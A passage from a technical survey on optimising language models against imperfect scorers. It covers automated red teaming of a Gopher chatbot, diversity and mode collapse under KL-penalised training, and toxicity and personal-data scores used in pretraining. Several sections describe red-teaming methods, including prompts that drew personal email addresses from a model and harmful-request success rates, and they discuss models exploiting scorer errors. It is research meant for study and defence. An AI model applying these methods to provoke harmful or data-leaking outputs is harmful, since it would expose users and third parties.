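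In their model, the best stopping distance grows as log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 nats of further optimisation. Because p can't be measured directly, researchers can use the rule to adjust a good stopping point when the data grow, but not to find the first one. The team hasn't yet tested the rule with human judges or with full reinforcement learning. Stopping at the peak also doesn't undo earlier exploitation, since selection favours answers that are overrated by chance from the first step.

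## Test questions rewarded by an offensive-language classifier

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a system misbehave, so that its developers can fix the faults before release. The inputs should vary, because a thousand questions that expose the same fault are little more useful than one. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write test questions, using a classifier's score as the reward. They measured the variety of the questions at three strengths of the KL penalty, so their results show how much variety was lost with each gain in the score.

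### Questions scored by their replies

The chatbot under test came from the AI company DeepMind and was built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. A second copy of Gopher wrote opening questions, the chatbot replied, and a classifier with 1.4 billion parameters estimated the probability p that the reply was offensive. The question writer's reward was −log(1 − p), or −3 if its output had no question mark. The chatbot did not change during training.

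When p is small, −log(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 adds only about 0.095 to the reward. As p approaches 1, the reward is almost equal to the log odds and grows without limit. A model whose questions nearly always get polite replies therefore learns little from this reward, while the replies that the classifier is most confident are offensive have a large effect on training.

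Before reinforcement learning, the team prompted Gopher for a list of questions to ask someone and collected half a million. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%), and the team trained Gopher to imitate the questions that drew them. The resulting model was both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference model. The training objective weighted the KL penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α, which is equivalent to setting β to α/(1 − α). The three values of α, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, correspond to β = 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43.

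The table compares 2,598 questions from each source. Self-BLEU is the BLEU score, from 0 to 100, between a question and the most similar of 1,000 others, so a higher score means less variety.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, prompted only | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% | 9.20 |
| Imitation of successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% | 8.94 |
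| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% | 8.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% | 7.63 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% | 6.81 |
| People | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% | 9.25 |

With the strongest penalty, reinforcement learning beat imitation by five points and lost almost no variety. Lowering α to 0.35 doubled the success rate but nearly halved the share of unique sequences.

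The formula for the best penalised policy may explain why such a small change mattered. It multiplies each question's reference probability by (1 − p)^(−1/β). Suppose the reference model writes two questions equally often, and the first always draws replies with p = 0.99 while the second always draws replies with p = 0.5. The best policy writes the first question about 350 times as often as the second at α = 0.4, and about 9,200 times as often at α = 0.3.

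With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The prompted model had already succeeded with a version of this question, so training amplified an existing pattern. As with the wedding stories, the reward for the theme did not fall as the policy repeated it. Some questions no longer made much sense, such as "If you can be invisible and be invisible, would you be invincible?"

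This policy drew 423 flagged replies per thousand questions, and the prompted model drew 37. A developer might still learn more from the prompted model. When the team sorted the prompted model's successful questions into 100 clusters, they found several separate faults in the model being tested, including tendencies to go along with a question's unethical premise and to give vulgar answers to questions about embarrassing moments.

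The human questions came from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. The policy with α = 0.4 produced questions that were about as successful and as varied. But the comparison favours the policy, because it was trained on this chatbot's replies, while the people were talking to other chatbots and had several turns to provoke them. One person opened with "Hello, how are you doing?" The human questions also exposed different faults from the policies' questions. The classifier judged 36% of the human questions offensive in themselves, compared with at most 19.5% from any of the trained policies.

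A smaller Gopher, with 7 billion parameters and examples of earlier successful questions in its prompt, reached that success rate without reinforcement learning. It drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7. Part of its advantage in variety came from the model itself, which had a Self-BLEU of 32.5 without the examples. However, 36% of its questions were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% for the policy with α = 0.4.

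### The classifier as trainer and judge

The same classifier supplied the reward and measured success, so some of the rise from 3.7% to 42.3% could come from questions that exploit its errors. Its accuracy was 84.5% on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, the dataset its training data came from. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, about half of the prompted model's 3.7% would be false alarms. The same error rate would explain little of the 42.3%, but training favours questions that cause more false alarms, so the rate could rise.

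The classifier flagged 46% of the replies that contained the word "invisibility". In one printed reply with that word, the chatbot picks invisibility as its superpower so that it can "get away with all sorts of stuff", which many readers would call cheeky at worst. Human ratings of a sample of replies, or a classifier trained on different data, would help to distinguish offensive replies from those flagged by mistake.

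Perez and colleagues found that the classifier was biased by turn position. It flagged questions 3.5 times as often as replies. In its training conversations, the person trying to cause trouble always spoke first, and utterances on odd-numbered turns were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive, so the classifier had learned to flag odd-numbered turns more often. When the team put the word "Hello" before each question, which moved the question to the second turn, the share of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5. The bias did not affect the reward, but only because the chatbot always replied on the second turn.

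### What measures of diversity miss

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a collapsed policy's outputs really are good on the dimensions the score measures. Detecting the loss of diversity requires a measure that compares outputs with one another, and every such measure misses some cases.

Self-BLEU compares wording. "If you were invisible, what would you do?" and "Suppose nobody could see you. How would you spend the day?" share almost no word sequences, so Self-BLEU would score them as varied. It would also score "What is your favourite song?" and "What is your favourite animal?" as near-duplicates.

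The entropy in the table measures how evenly a set of questions spreads over different three-word sequences. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common sequences that would have the same entropy, which is about 9,900 for the prompted model and 900 for the policy with the weakest penalty. Like Self-BLEU, entropy reflects only wording. It also tends to grow with the amount of text, so only samples of similar size can be compared fairly.

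Embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, come closer to capturing meaning. The similarity of two texts is measured by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Artificial Hivemind* to argue that language models converge on the same answers. They drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests.

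Any two answers to the same request are likely to be more alike than answers to unrelated requests, because they share a topic and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of responses that express different ideas in answer to the same request, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 when a language model sorted the responses by idea, and 0.72 when an algorithm grouped them by embedding. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang's tests. The models' answers are therefore more alike than the shared request explains, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

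Nobody knows how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 new responses about time from 15 models used the metaphor of time as a river, but human writers have also used it since antiquity. The team ran a small pilot to collect human answers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Embedding measures can also exaggerate an increase in variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of directions over which the embeddings spread rose from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The most common idea did become less common, though: its share of the responses that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%.

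Another approach uses an entailment classifier to look for contradictions between outputs. It catches differences in content that embeddings miss, but it rewards mistakes. If one summary of an article has the plane landing and another has it crashing, the pair counts as diverse even though at least one of them is wrong.

Measured diversity depends as much on which outputs are compared as on the measure used. Diversity within a prompt is the variation among several outputs for the same request, while diversity across prompts is the variation among outputs for different requests. A model that always gives the same summary of an article, but a different summary for each article, has no diversity within a prompt but plenty across prompts. Perez's question writer always worked from a single prompt, so its results only show diversity within a prompt.

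### Which stage of training narrows the outputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured variety both among outputs for the same input and across inputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward model built from human preference labels. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitation and then by RLHF with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. RLHF substantially reduced variety among summaries of the same post, both in wording and in embedding distance, but reduced variety across posts much less. The entailment measure showed no meaningful difference in either case.

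Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model kept variety across posts at least as high as imitation did, measured by both wording and embeddings, so the reward model alone cannot explain that loss of variety. Lighter optimisation is a likely reason for the difference, since best-of-16 has a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the imitation model. GPT-4, as judge, also rated the best-of-16 summaries above those of the RLHF policy.

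A stronger KL penalty lowered the quality of the summaries and made the summaries of each post even more alike. The best penalised policy approaches the reference model as the penalty weight β grows, so this result probably reflects how training went rather than what the objective favours. The team also tested models that follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences in diversity, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

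In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed a model through more stages. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after every stage of training. The Think and Instruct versions were both trained first by imitation, then by direct preference optimisation (which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model), and finally by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and no KL penalty. The RL-Zero versions skipped the first two stages. The table shows the change in embedding distance within a prompt, as a percentage of the original model's distance, averaged over 15 tasks.

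| Version | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the narrowing came before reinforcement learning began. Think lost most of its variety when it imitated solutions from only two other models. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model, then imitated a wider range of sources and regained a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that imitation can make outputs too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

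RL-Zero's outputs were diverse but weaker than those of the final Think and Instruct models. Judges preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, but preferred RL-Zero's only about half the time. RL-Zero's rewards did not cover stories, so training put little pressure on the model to change how it wrote them.

Some of the loss in diversity was also desirable, because wrong answers add variety. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs only. On a test of following format instructions, 83% of the decline remained, so the correct outputs had become more alike. On two coding tests, 38% and less than 10% of the decline remained.

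Variety of wording and variety of meaning sometimes moved in opposite directions. On story prompts, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its average embedding distance, which measures variety of meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20, a drop that a study of wording alone would have missed.

These results fit earlier evidence against attributing every collapse to reinforcement learning. That evidence came from Conjecture's comparison of OpenAI models and from text-davinci-002, which was repetitive even though it was trained without reinforcement learning. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by imitation, partly on model outputs that labellers had rated highly, so selecting examples by score could still have narrowed its outputs.

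Reinforcement learning could still be responsible for the focus on invisibility in Perez's experiment. The three policies started from the same imitation model and differed in the weight of the penalty, so the imitation data cannot explain why one wrote about invisibility so much more than another. Olmo's reinforcement learning also used mostly checkable rewards, which often give different outputs the same score, while a classifier almost always scores them differently.

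### Tied scores and unequal starting probabilities

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used the formula for the best penalised policy to examine how varied that policy is. Suppose the reference model writes one correct answer, A, 60% of the time, another correct answer, B, 4% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If both correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0 and β is small, the best policy writes A 94% of the time and B 6%. A weaker penalty makes wrong answers rarer, but A stays 15 times as likely as B at every value of β because e^(r/β) multiplies both probabilities by the same amount.

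Small differences in score have large effects when β is small. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value. At that β, the best policy writes A about 330,000 times as often as B if B scores 0.01 less than A, and writes B about 1,500 times as often as A if B scores 0.01 more. Training with the reward model that scored correct Wimbledon winners 18 points apart would leave almost no variety among them.

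Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse depends partly on the definition of collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it does, in the sense that every answer the reference model could write keeps some probability. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy diverse only if all the high-scoring answers are common. An answer that appears once in 330,000 outputs meets the proof's standard, but few users would ever see it. In the tie, the policy keeps all of the reference model's variety among correct answers but still fails GX-Chen's test.

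The training process can also narrow outputs further than the objective requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to write either 1 or 2 and gave both the same reward. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the policy ended up writing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. Equal rewards should have preserved the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, the objective does not explain why the other number disappeared.

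Chance in sampling is a likely cause. An answer that happens to appear more often in a batch gets more reinforcement, so the policy writes it more often in the next batch. An answer that stops appearing gets no reinforcement. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting without a KL penalty, this process always ends on a single answer if training goes on long enough with small steps. Real training stops much sooner, which helps explain how RL-Zero kept 93% of its diversity.

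A model may also collapse because it is too limited to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight tiny models that predict each token only from the one before. With a weak penalty, the share of valid outputs rose from between 25% and 42% to nearly 100%, while entropy fell towards zero. The models could represent more varied policies, but the one closest to the ideal distribution, by one standard measure, produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. A large language model is far more flexible, so the conflict between variety and validity should be milder.

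*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that a stronger penalty preserves some diversity but lowers accuracy on the training tasks, because it also discourages good answers that the starting model rarely gives.

### Paying for variety

The most direct remedy is to reward repetition less. Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a bonus for questions that differ from earlier ones in wording and in embedding. A policy that kept writing about invisibility would receive less reward. Hong and colleagues reported a wider range of questions, with success rates at least as high as those of earlier methods. However, a reworded question can still earn the bonus for wording, and odd text can earn a bonus because it is nearly always new.

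Researchers at OpenAI proposed a different approach later that year. A language model first lists many kinds of fault to look for. Each attempt has its own goal and grading rule, and receives a higher reward if it differs from previous attempts. A question about invisibility might satisfy one rule but would fail most of the others. The variety depends on the list, so a fault that the list omits may go untested, and each additional grading rule adds errors that the policy can exploit.

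A general reward for randomness is less reliable. In Ziegler's sentiment experiment, an entropy bonus only made the gibberish more varied. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such a bonus does not stop a policy from collapsing once it is confident in a poor solution. The paper proposes training the policy to match a distribution over good answers instead.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome. In ordinary training, an answer that the policy writes nine times as often as another gets nine times as many chances to be reinforced. Dividing by the probability cancels this advantage, and the policy moves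 towards writing each outcome in proportion to its reward, so answers with equal scores become equally common. In practice, a very rare outcome gets a very large reward when it appears, which makes training noisy. The same idea can also be worded in many ways, so its total probability is hard to calculate.

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reward. They set a threshold for good answers and choose one of them, z, as an anchor, usually the good answer most probable under the reference model ρ. Any answer y above the threshold then receives

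R(y) = r(z) + β log(ρ(z)/ρ(y))

and the scores of other answers stay the same. Putting this into the formula for the best policy makes ρ(y) cancel, so every good answer ends up with the same probability, ρ(z)e^(r(z)/β)/Z. In the example with the ratio of 15 to 1, B's bonus at β = 0.1 would be 0.27. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with this reward learned to write both about equally often.

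The team also trained a small Qwen model on creative requests, using a reward model to score its outputs. RLOO in the table is a policy-gradient method that uses the mean score of the other outputs as its baseline. The last row shows the KL divergence in the opposite direction from usual.

| Method | Training reward | Score from a separate reward model | Variety of wording | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
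|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| Anchored reward, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| Anchored reward, opposite KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Training reward was about 1% lower than with RLOO, and the score from the separate reward model rose. The gain in distinct answers is less certain. The largest gain, 0.74 over RLOO, is about twice its standard error, and the version with the usual KL penalty gained well under one standard error. Neither version restored the embedding distance lost in training. In a test on a model that designs drug molecules, the anchored reward increased the average number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, while a broader measure of structural variety fell from 67 to 59, a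 drop within the noise.

The anchored reward also weakens the protection that the KL penalty normally provides, because for answers above the threshold, the bonus exactly offsets the penalty for being improbable under the reference model. If the scorer overrates a gibberish string, the best policy writes it as often as any good answer, and there are far more possible gibberish strings than good answers. Training may never sample such strings, but the reward doesn't discourage them. The method also spreads probability evenly over texts rather than ideas, so a hundred wordings of the question about invisibility would together be a hundred times as probable as a question with only one wording.

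## Toxicity, personal-data and code-style scorers used during pretraining

A scorer can also grade existing text. The model then learns from scored examples rather than by searching for outputs that score well, so it should have fewer chances to find the scorer's mistakes. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested several versions of this idea during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Deleting all the objectionable text would also remove what a model could learn from it about language and the world, so they looked for ways to let a model learn from such text without imitating it.

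### Three scorers

Detoxify is a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. It was trained on human-labelled online comments. The score R is the negative of this probability. Most of those comments were short, so the team split documents into sentences and scored each one.

Scrubadub detects personal data. It uses patterns to find items such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and a small language-processing model to find names of people, places and organisations. The score is minus the number of items found per character. This is a loose proxy for privacy, since a sentence about Napoleon in Paris contains two items but no private information.

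The third scorer, pycodestyle, is a program that checks Python code against PEP 8, the language's official style guide. The score is minus the number of violations per character, and it doesn't depend on whether the code works.

The models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The tokens came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public text collection, for toxicity and personal data, and from 1.5 million Python files for code style.

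### Five ways to use the scores

Ordinary pretraining maximises log π(x), the log probability of each document x. The five alternatives instead maximise the objectives below, where s₁, s₂ and so on are the document's sentences (or lines of code) and t is a threshold on the score.

- Filtering: log π(x) if the document's average score is above t, and 0 otherwise.
- Conditional training: log π(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …), where each c is a tag, "good" if the next sentence scores at least t and "bad" if it doesn't.
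- Unlikelihood: Σ log π(sᵢ | earlier text) over the good sentences, plus α Σ log(1 − π(token | earlier text)) over the tokens of the bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression: Σ log π(sᵢ | earlier text) × e^(R(sᵢ)/β).
- Advantage-weighted regression: α Σ log π(token | earlier text) × e^((R(sᵢ) − V)/β) − (1 − α) Σ (V − R(sᵢ))², where V is the model's own running prediction of the sentence's score.

Suppose a document has two sentences, "The match ended in a draw. The referee is an idiot.", and Detoxify gives them toxicity probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.9. The table shows how each method treats them under the team's settings for toxicity. The last row assumes that the model predicted scores of −0.1 and −0.5.

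| Method | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | weight 1 | weight 1 |
| Filtering | discarded | discarded |
| Conditional training | learned after "good" | learned after "bad" |
| Unlikelihood | weight 1 | every token made less likely |
| Reward-weighted | weight 1.00 | weight 0.41 |
| Advantage-weighted | weight 1.10 | weight 0.67 |

Filtering removes harmless sentences along with insults. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of "the" and "is" as well as "idiot". Reward weighting barely discourages insults, because with β = 1 even a sentence scored as certainly toxic keeps 37% of its weight. Advantage weighting reduces the weight even less when the model has predicted the toxicity.

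Under conditional training, the log probability of the tagged document has four terms:

log π(good) + log π(s₁ | good) + log π(bad | good, s₁) + log π(s₂ | good, s₁, bad)

The fourth term trains the model on the insult at full weight, but with a "bad" tag before it. To generate text, the developer supplies a "good" tag at the start and sets the probability of further tags to zero. Tagging individual sentences worked much better than tagging whole documents. Leaving 1% of sentences untagged slightly improved the model's general ability.

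The toxicity threshold was a probability of 0.00056, so even a sentence with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic got a "bad" tag. That tag must have covered a lot of text that hardly anyone would object to.

### What improved and what it cost

The team sampled 4,096 texts from each model. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, where it was still falling when training ended. Filtering was usually the next best method and beat conditional training on code style. The two weighted methods improved the scores only slightly, as expected given their mild weights.

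To measure general ability, the team fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-data models on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The table shows average scores.

| Method | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
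| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training barely reduced performance here. The poor results for the two weighted toxicity models may have more to do with their training settings than with the weighting methods. Those models used batches of 1,024, while the others used batches of 64, so they made a sixteenth as many updates. On personal data, where advantage weighting used batches of 64, it did as well as ordinary pretraining.

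Code was harder than the other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, conditional training did worse than ordinary pretraining, and only filtering matched it, when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. But filtering lost the most ability of any method on code by the team's other measure, divergence from a much stronger OpenAI model.

Conditional training and filtering somewhat reduced the variety of words across samples. The other three methods preserved that variety but led to slightly more repeated words within a sample. No model collapsed onto a few outputs, presumably because each was still trained to imitate a large and varied body of text.

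The team also had InstructGPT write prompts designed to provoke bad outputs over ten rounds, using successful prompts from earlier rounds as examples. On average, conditional training held up far better than ordinary pretraining on toxicity and personal data, but the scores kept getting worse each round without levelling off. Among the prompts printed in the paper, the most effective on toxicity drew an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the conditional one. On personal data, the conditional model did worse, producing 0.058 items per character against the ordinary model's 0.036. The prompt that worked on the conditional model was a list of five email addresses, which is strong evidence that more addresses will follow, whatever the tag at the start.

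### Feedback from the start or only at the end

Developers usually apply feedback after pretraining. To compare late feedback with feedback throughout pretraining, Korbak and colleagues trained models normally on the first 50% or 90% of the data and used the scores only for the rest. The model trained conditionally from the start produced 0.0013 items of personal data per character, against 0.0018 for the model that got feedback in the second half and 0.0023 for the one that got it in the last tenth. After ten rounds of hostile prompts, the model with feedback throughout was about as bad as a late-feedback model after one round.

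The comparison is somewhat unfair to late feedback. Adding two new tags to a trained model disrupted it for about 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. The team also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the usual late method, but left it out because their results were not competitive. The experiment therefore shows an advantage over late imitation training but doesn't establish one over well-tuned reinforcement learning.

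A larger problem, shared with Perez's red-teaming experiment, is that the same scorers were used for training and evaluation, so some of the fall in toxicity could be a shift towards text that Detoxify wrongly scores as non-toxic. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) provides a partial check. Its models were pretrained with each document's web address but no toxicity labels, and starting an output with Wikipedia's address still lowered its Detoxify score. A label can therefore reduce the score without having come from Detoxify. But Detoxify may also rate encyclopaedic prose as safe regardless of its content.

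### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text after removing documents that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. The researchers used human raters to test this kind of training, and also tried rejecting or steering outputs during generation.

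The raters agreed that the interventions made the models less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most of the outputs that Perspective still rated as probably toxic to be false alarms. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's flagged outputs.

The share of flags that are false alarms can rise even if the model hasn't exploited the classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of outputs are toxic, 18% of the flags are wrong. If training reduces toxic outputs to 0.5%, 83% of the flags are wrong, although the classifier's error rates haven't changed. At that point, further reductions in the score would come mostly from removing harmless text, whether or not the model has exploited the classifier.

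Much of that text is by or about particular groups. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well. After filtering, it predicted both less well, and the decline was larger for sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, its predictions worsened most on text about Hispanic Americans. They also worsened more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, and Perspective was more likely to flag the African-American English tweets as toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traces the same effect to the classifiers' training data, where the toxic label often coincides with African-American English and with mentions of minorities.

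The bias also distorts evaluation. When the filtered model generated 25 continuations for each tweet in the two dialects, Perspective scored at least one as toxic for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the others. Human raters gave the two sets average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

Strict filtering also made the model worse in general. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, and it predicted web text only about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters.

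The size and direction of the bias depend on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over web pages that mention identifiable people. A classifier trained on the Jigsaw collection of labelled comments removed 0.9% of sentences mentioning Western women and 0.3% of those mentioning Western men. Perspective removed about 0.1% of each. A quality filter that favoured pages resembling those popular on Reddit removed 33% of the sentences mentioning Western women and 45% of those mentioning Western men.

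### Larger models and richer labels

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used scored data at a much larger scale, training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rated web documents from 0 (safe) to 5, using a classifier trained on 10,000 examples labelled by a GPT-4 model, with a second language model as a check. They had a language model rewrite unsafe documents with explanations of the harm, and turn the worst into refusals and moral lessons. In another version, they also inserted a warning tag throughout the unsafe text. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the finished models were trained further on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training.

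| Pretraining data | Successful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe documents | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags, avoided during generation | about 8% |

Training only on safe text gave worse results, which supports Korbak's decision to keep objectionable text in the data. When the team added the warning tag only during fine-tuning, about 30% of requests succeeded, so early labelling seems to help at this scale too.

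Whether labels should start at the beginning of pretraining depends on how the developer uses them. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of the pretraining tokens. Starting immediately worked best when the generation method steered away from the warning tag. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the measures began after 20% or 60%.

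Classifier errors remain common at this scale. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, scored 500 billion tokens of text with Maini's classifier and had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck 975 documents that the classifier had placed in the most severe category. Claude confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, safety data sheets and source code.

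The harm from such an error depends on how the label is used. Minder and colleagues used the scores to choose documents in which to insert a short comment in the voice of a well-behaved assistant, so a false alarm added about 50 unnecessary tokens. A filter would have deleted the safety data sheet, and a warning tag would have trained the model to treat it as dangerous. Maini's finished model refused 33.2% of benign prompts, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for Minder's models of the same size. But when Minder's team fine-tuned Maini's base model on their own data, the refusal rate fell to 17.3%, so the pretraining labels can't be the only cause.

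Other work uses more than two tags. Each pretraining example for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model, begins with a description of its type, language, subject and source, which is meant to make learning more efficient. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that putting quality scores before the text speeds up pretraining only if the scores are fine-grained.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, addressed the weakness that the list of email addresses exposed. When a model has to infer what kind of text it is writing, its prediction is an average over the possible kinds, f:

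p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)

Whoever writes the prompt controls the second factor. A tag at the start helps determine f, but it is part of the same text sequence as the prompt, so later text can outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues gave their 3-billion-parameter model a separate channel for labels, which the text cannot alter. They also joined unrelated passages during training, so that the labels often predicted the next passage better than the preceding text did. The model resisted hostile prompts better than open models of similar size. It uses 844 labels covering a wide range of topics and styles, because a developer who trains with only "good" and "bad" toxicity tags must restart pretraining to control anything else.

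### Whether labels prevent proxy exploitation

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) presents conditional training as another way to condition a model on preferences. An ideal conditional model given the "good" tag would behave like the hard cut-off described for stories, which gives text no extra credit for an extreme score. The gibberish that fools a reward model hardly ever occurs in web pages, so labelling those pages can't teach a model to write it.

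Filtering also puts limited optimization pressure on the scorer. If a share k of documents passes the filter, a model that imitates them perfectly has a KL divergence of log(1/k) from one that imitates the whole collection. Welbl's strictest filter kept 22% of documents, which gives 1.5 nats per document, less than half the 3.2 nats of best-of-64 sampling.

Yet 1.5 nats was enough to make the model worse at African-American English. When a scorer makes the same error thousands of times in the training data, the model can learn it without searching for it. Suppose 5% of sentences are in some dialect, and the scorer tags 40% of them "bad", against 20% of other sentences. An accurate model given the "good" tag then writes the dialect 3.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same scorer, with a weak penalty, could reduce that to almost nothing. Labels therefore protect well against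 rare errors that only a search would find, but they pass on common errors in proportion to their frequency.

Quality filters, which keep the web pages that a classifier rates highest, have the same limitation. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that this filtering improved benchmark results, but that strict filtering often made models worse at predicting the high-quality texts the classifier had learned from. The classifier scores pages higher for being unlike ordinary web text as well as for resembling good text, and the team concludes that its score tracks style and subject more than quality.

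Some optimisation against the scorer can also return in other ways. Korbak and colleagues chose their settings partly by the toxicity of the resulting samples, which is a mild form of best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. Maini's generation method drafts several continuations at once and, at every step, discards the half most likely to lead to a warning tag. This is a search against a learned scorer, although the method still picks fluent text from what remains.

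*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their content. Three popular quality classifiers gave the new versions higher scores on average, and 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted. Someone who wants to plant a text in a future model's training data could use the same method, and the model would learn from it as an example of good writing.

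## Chat replies rewarded by written rules that a language model checks

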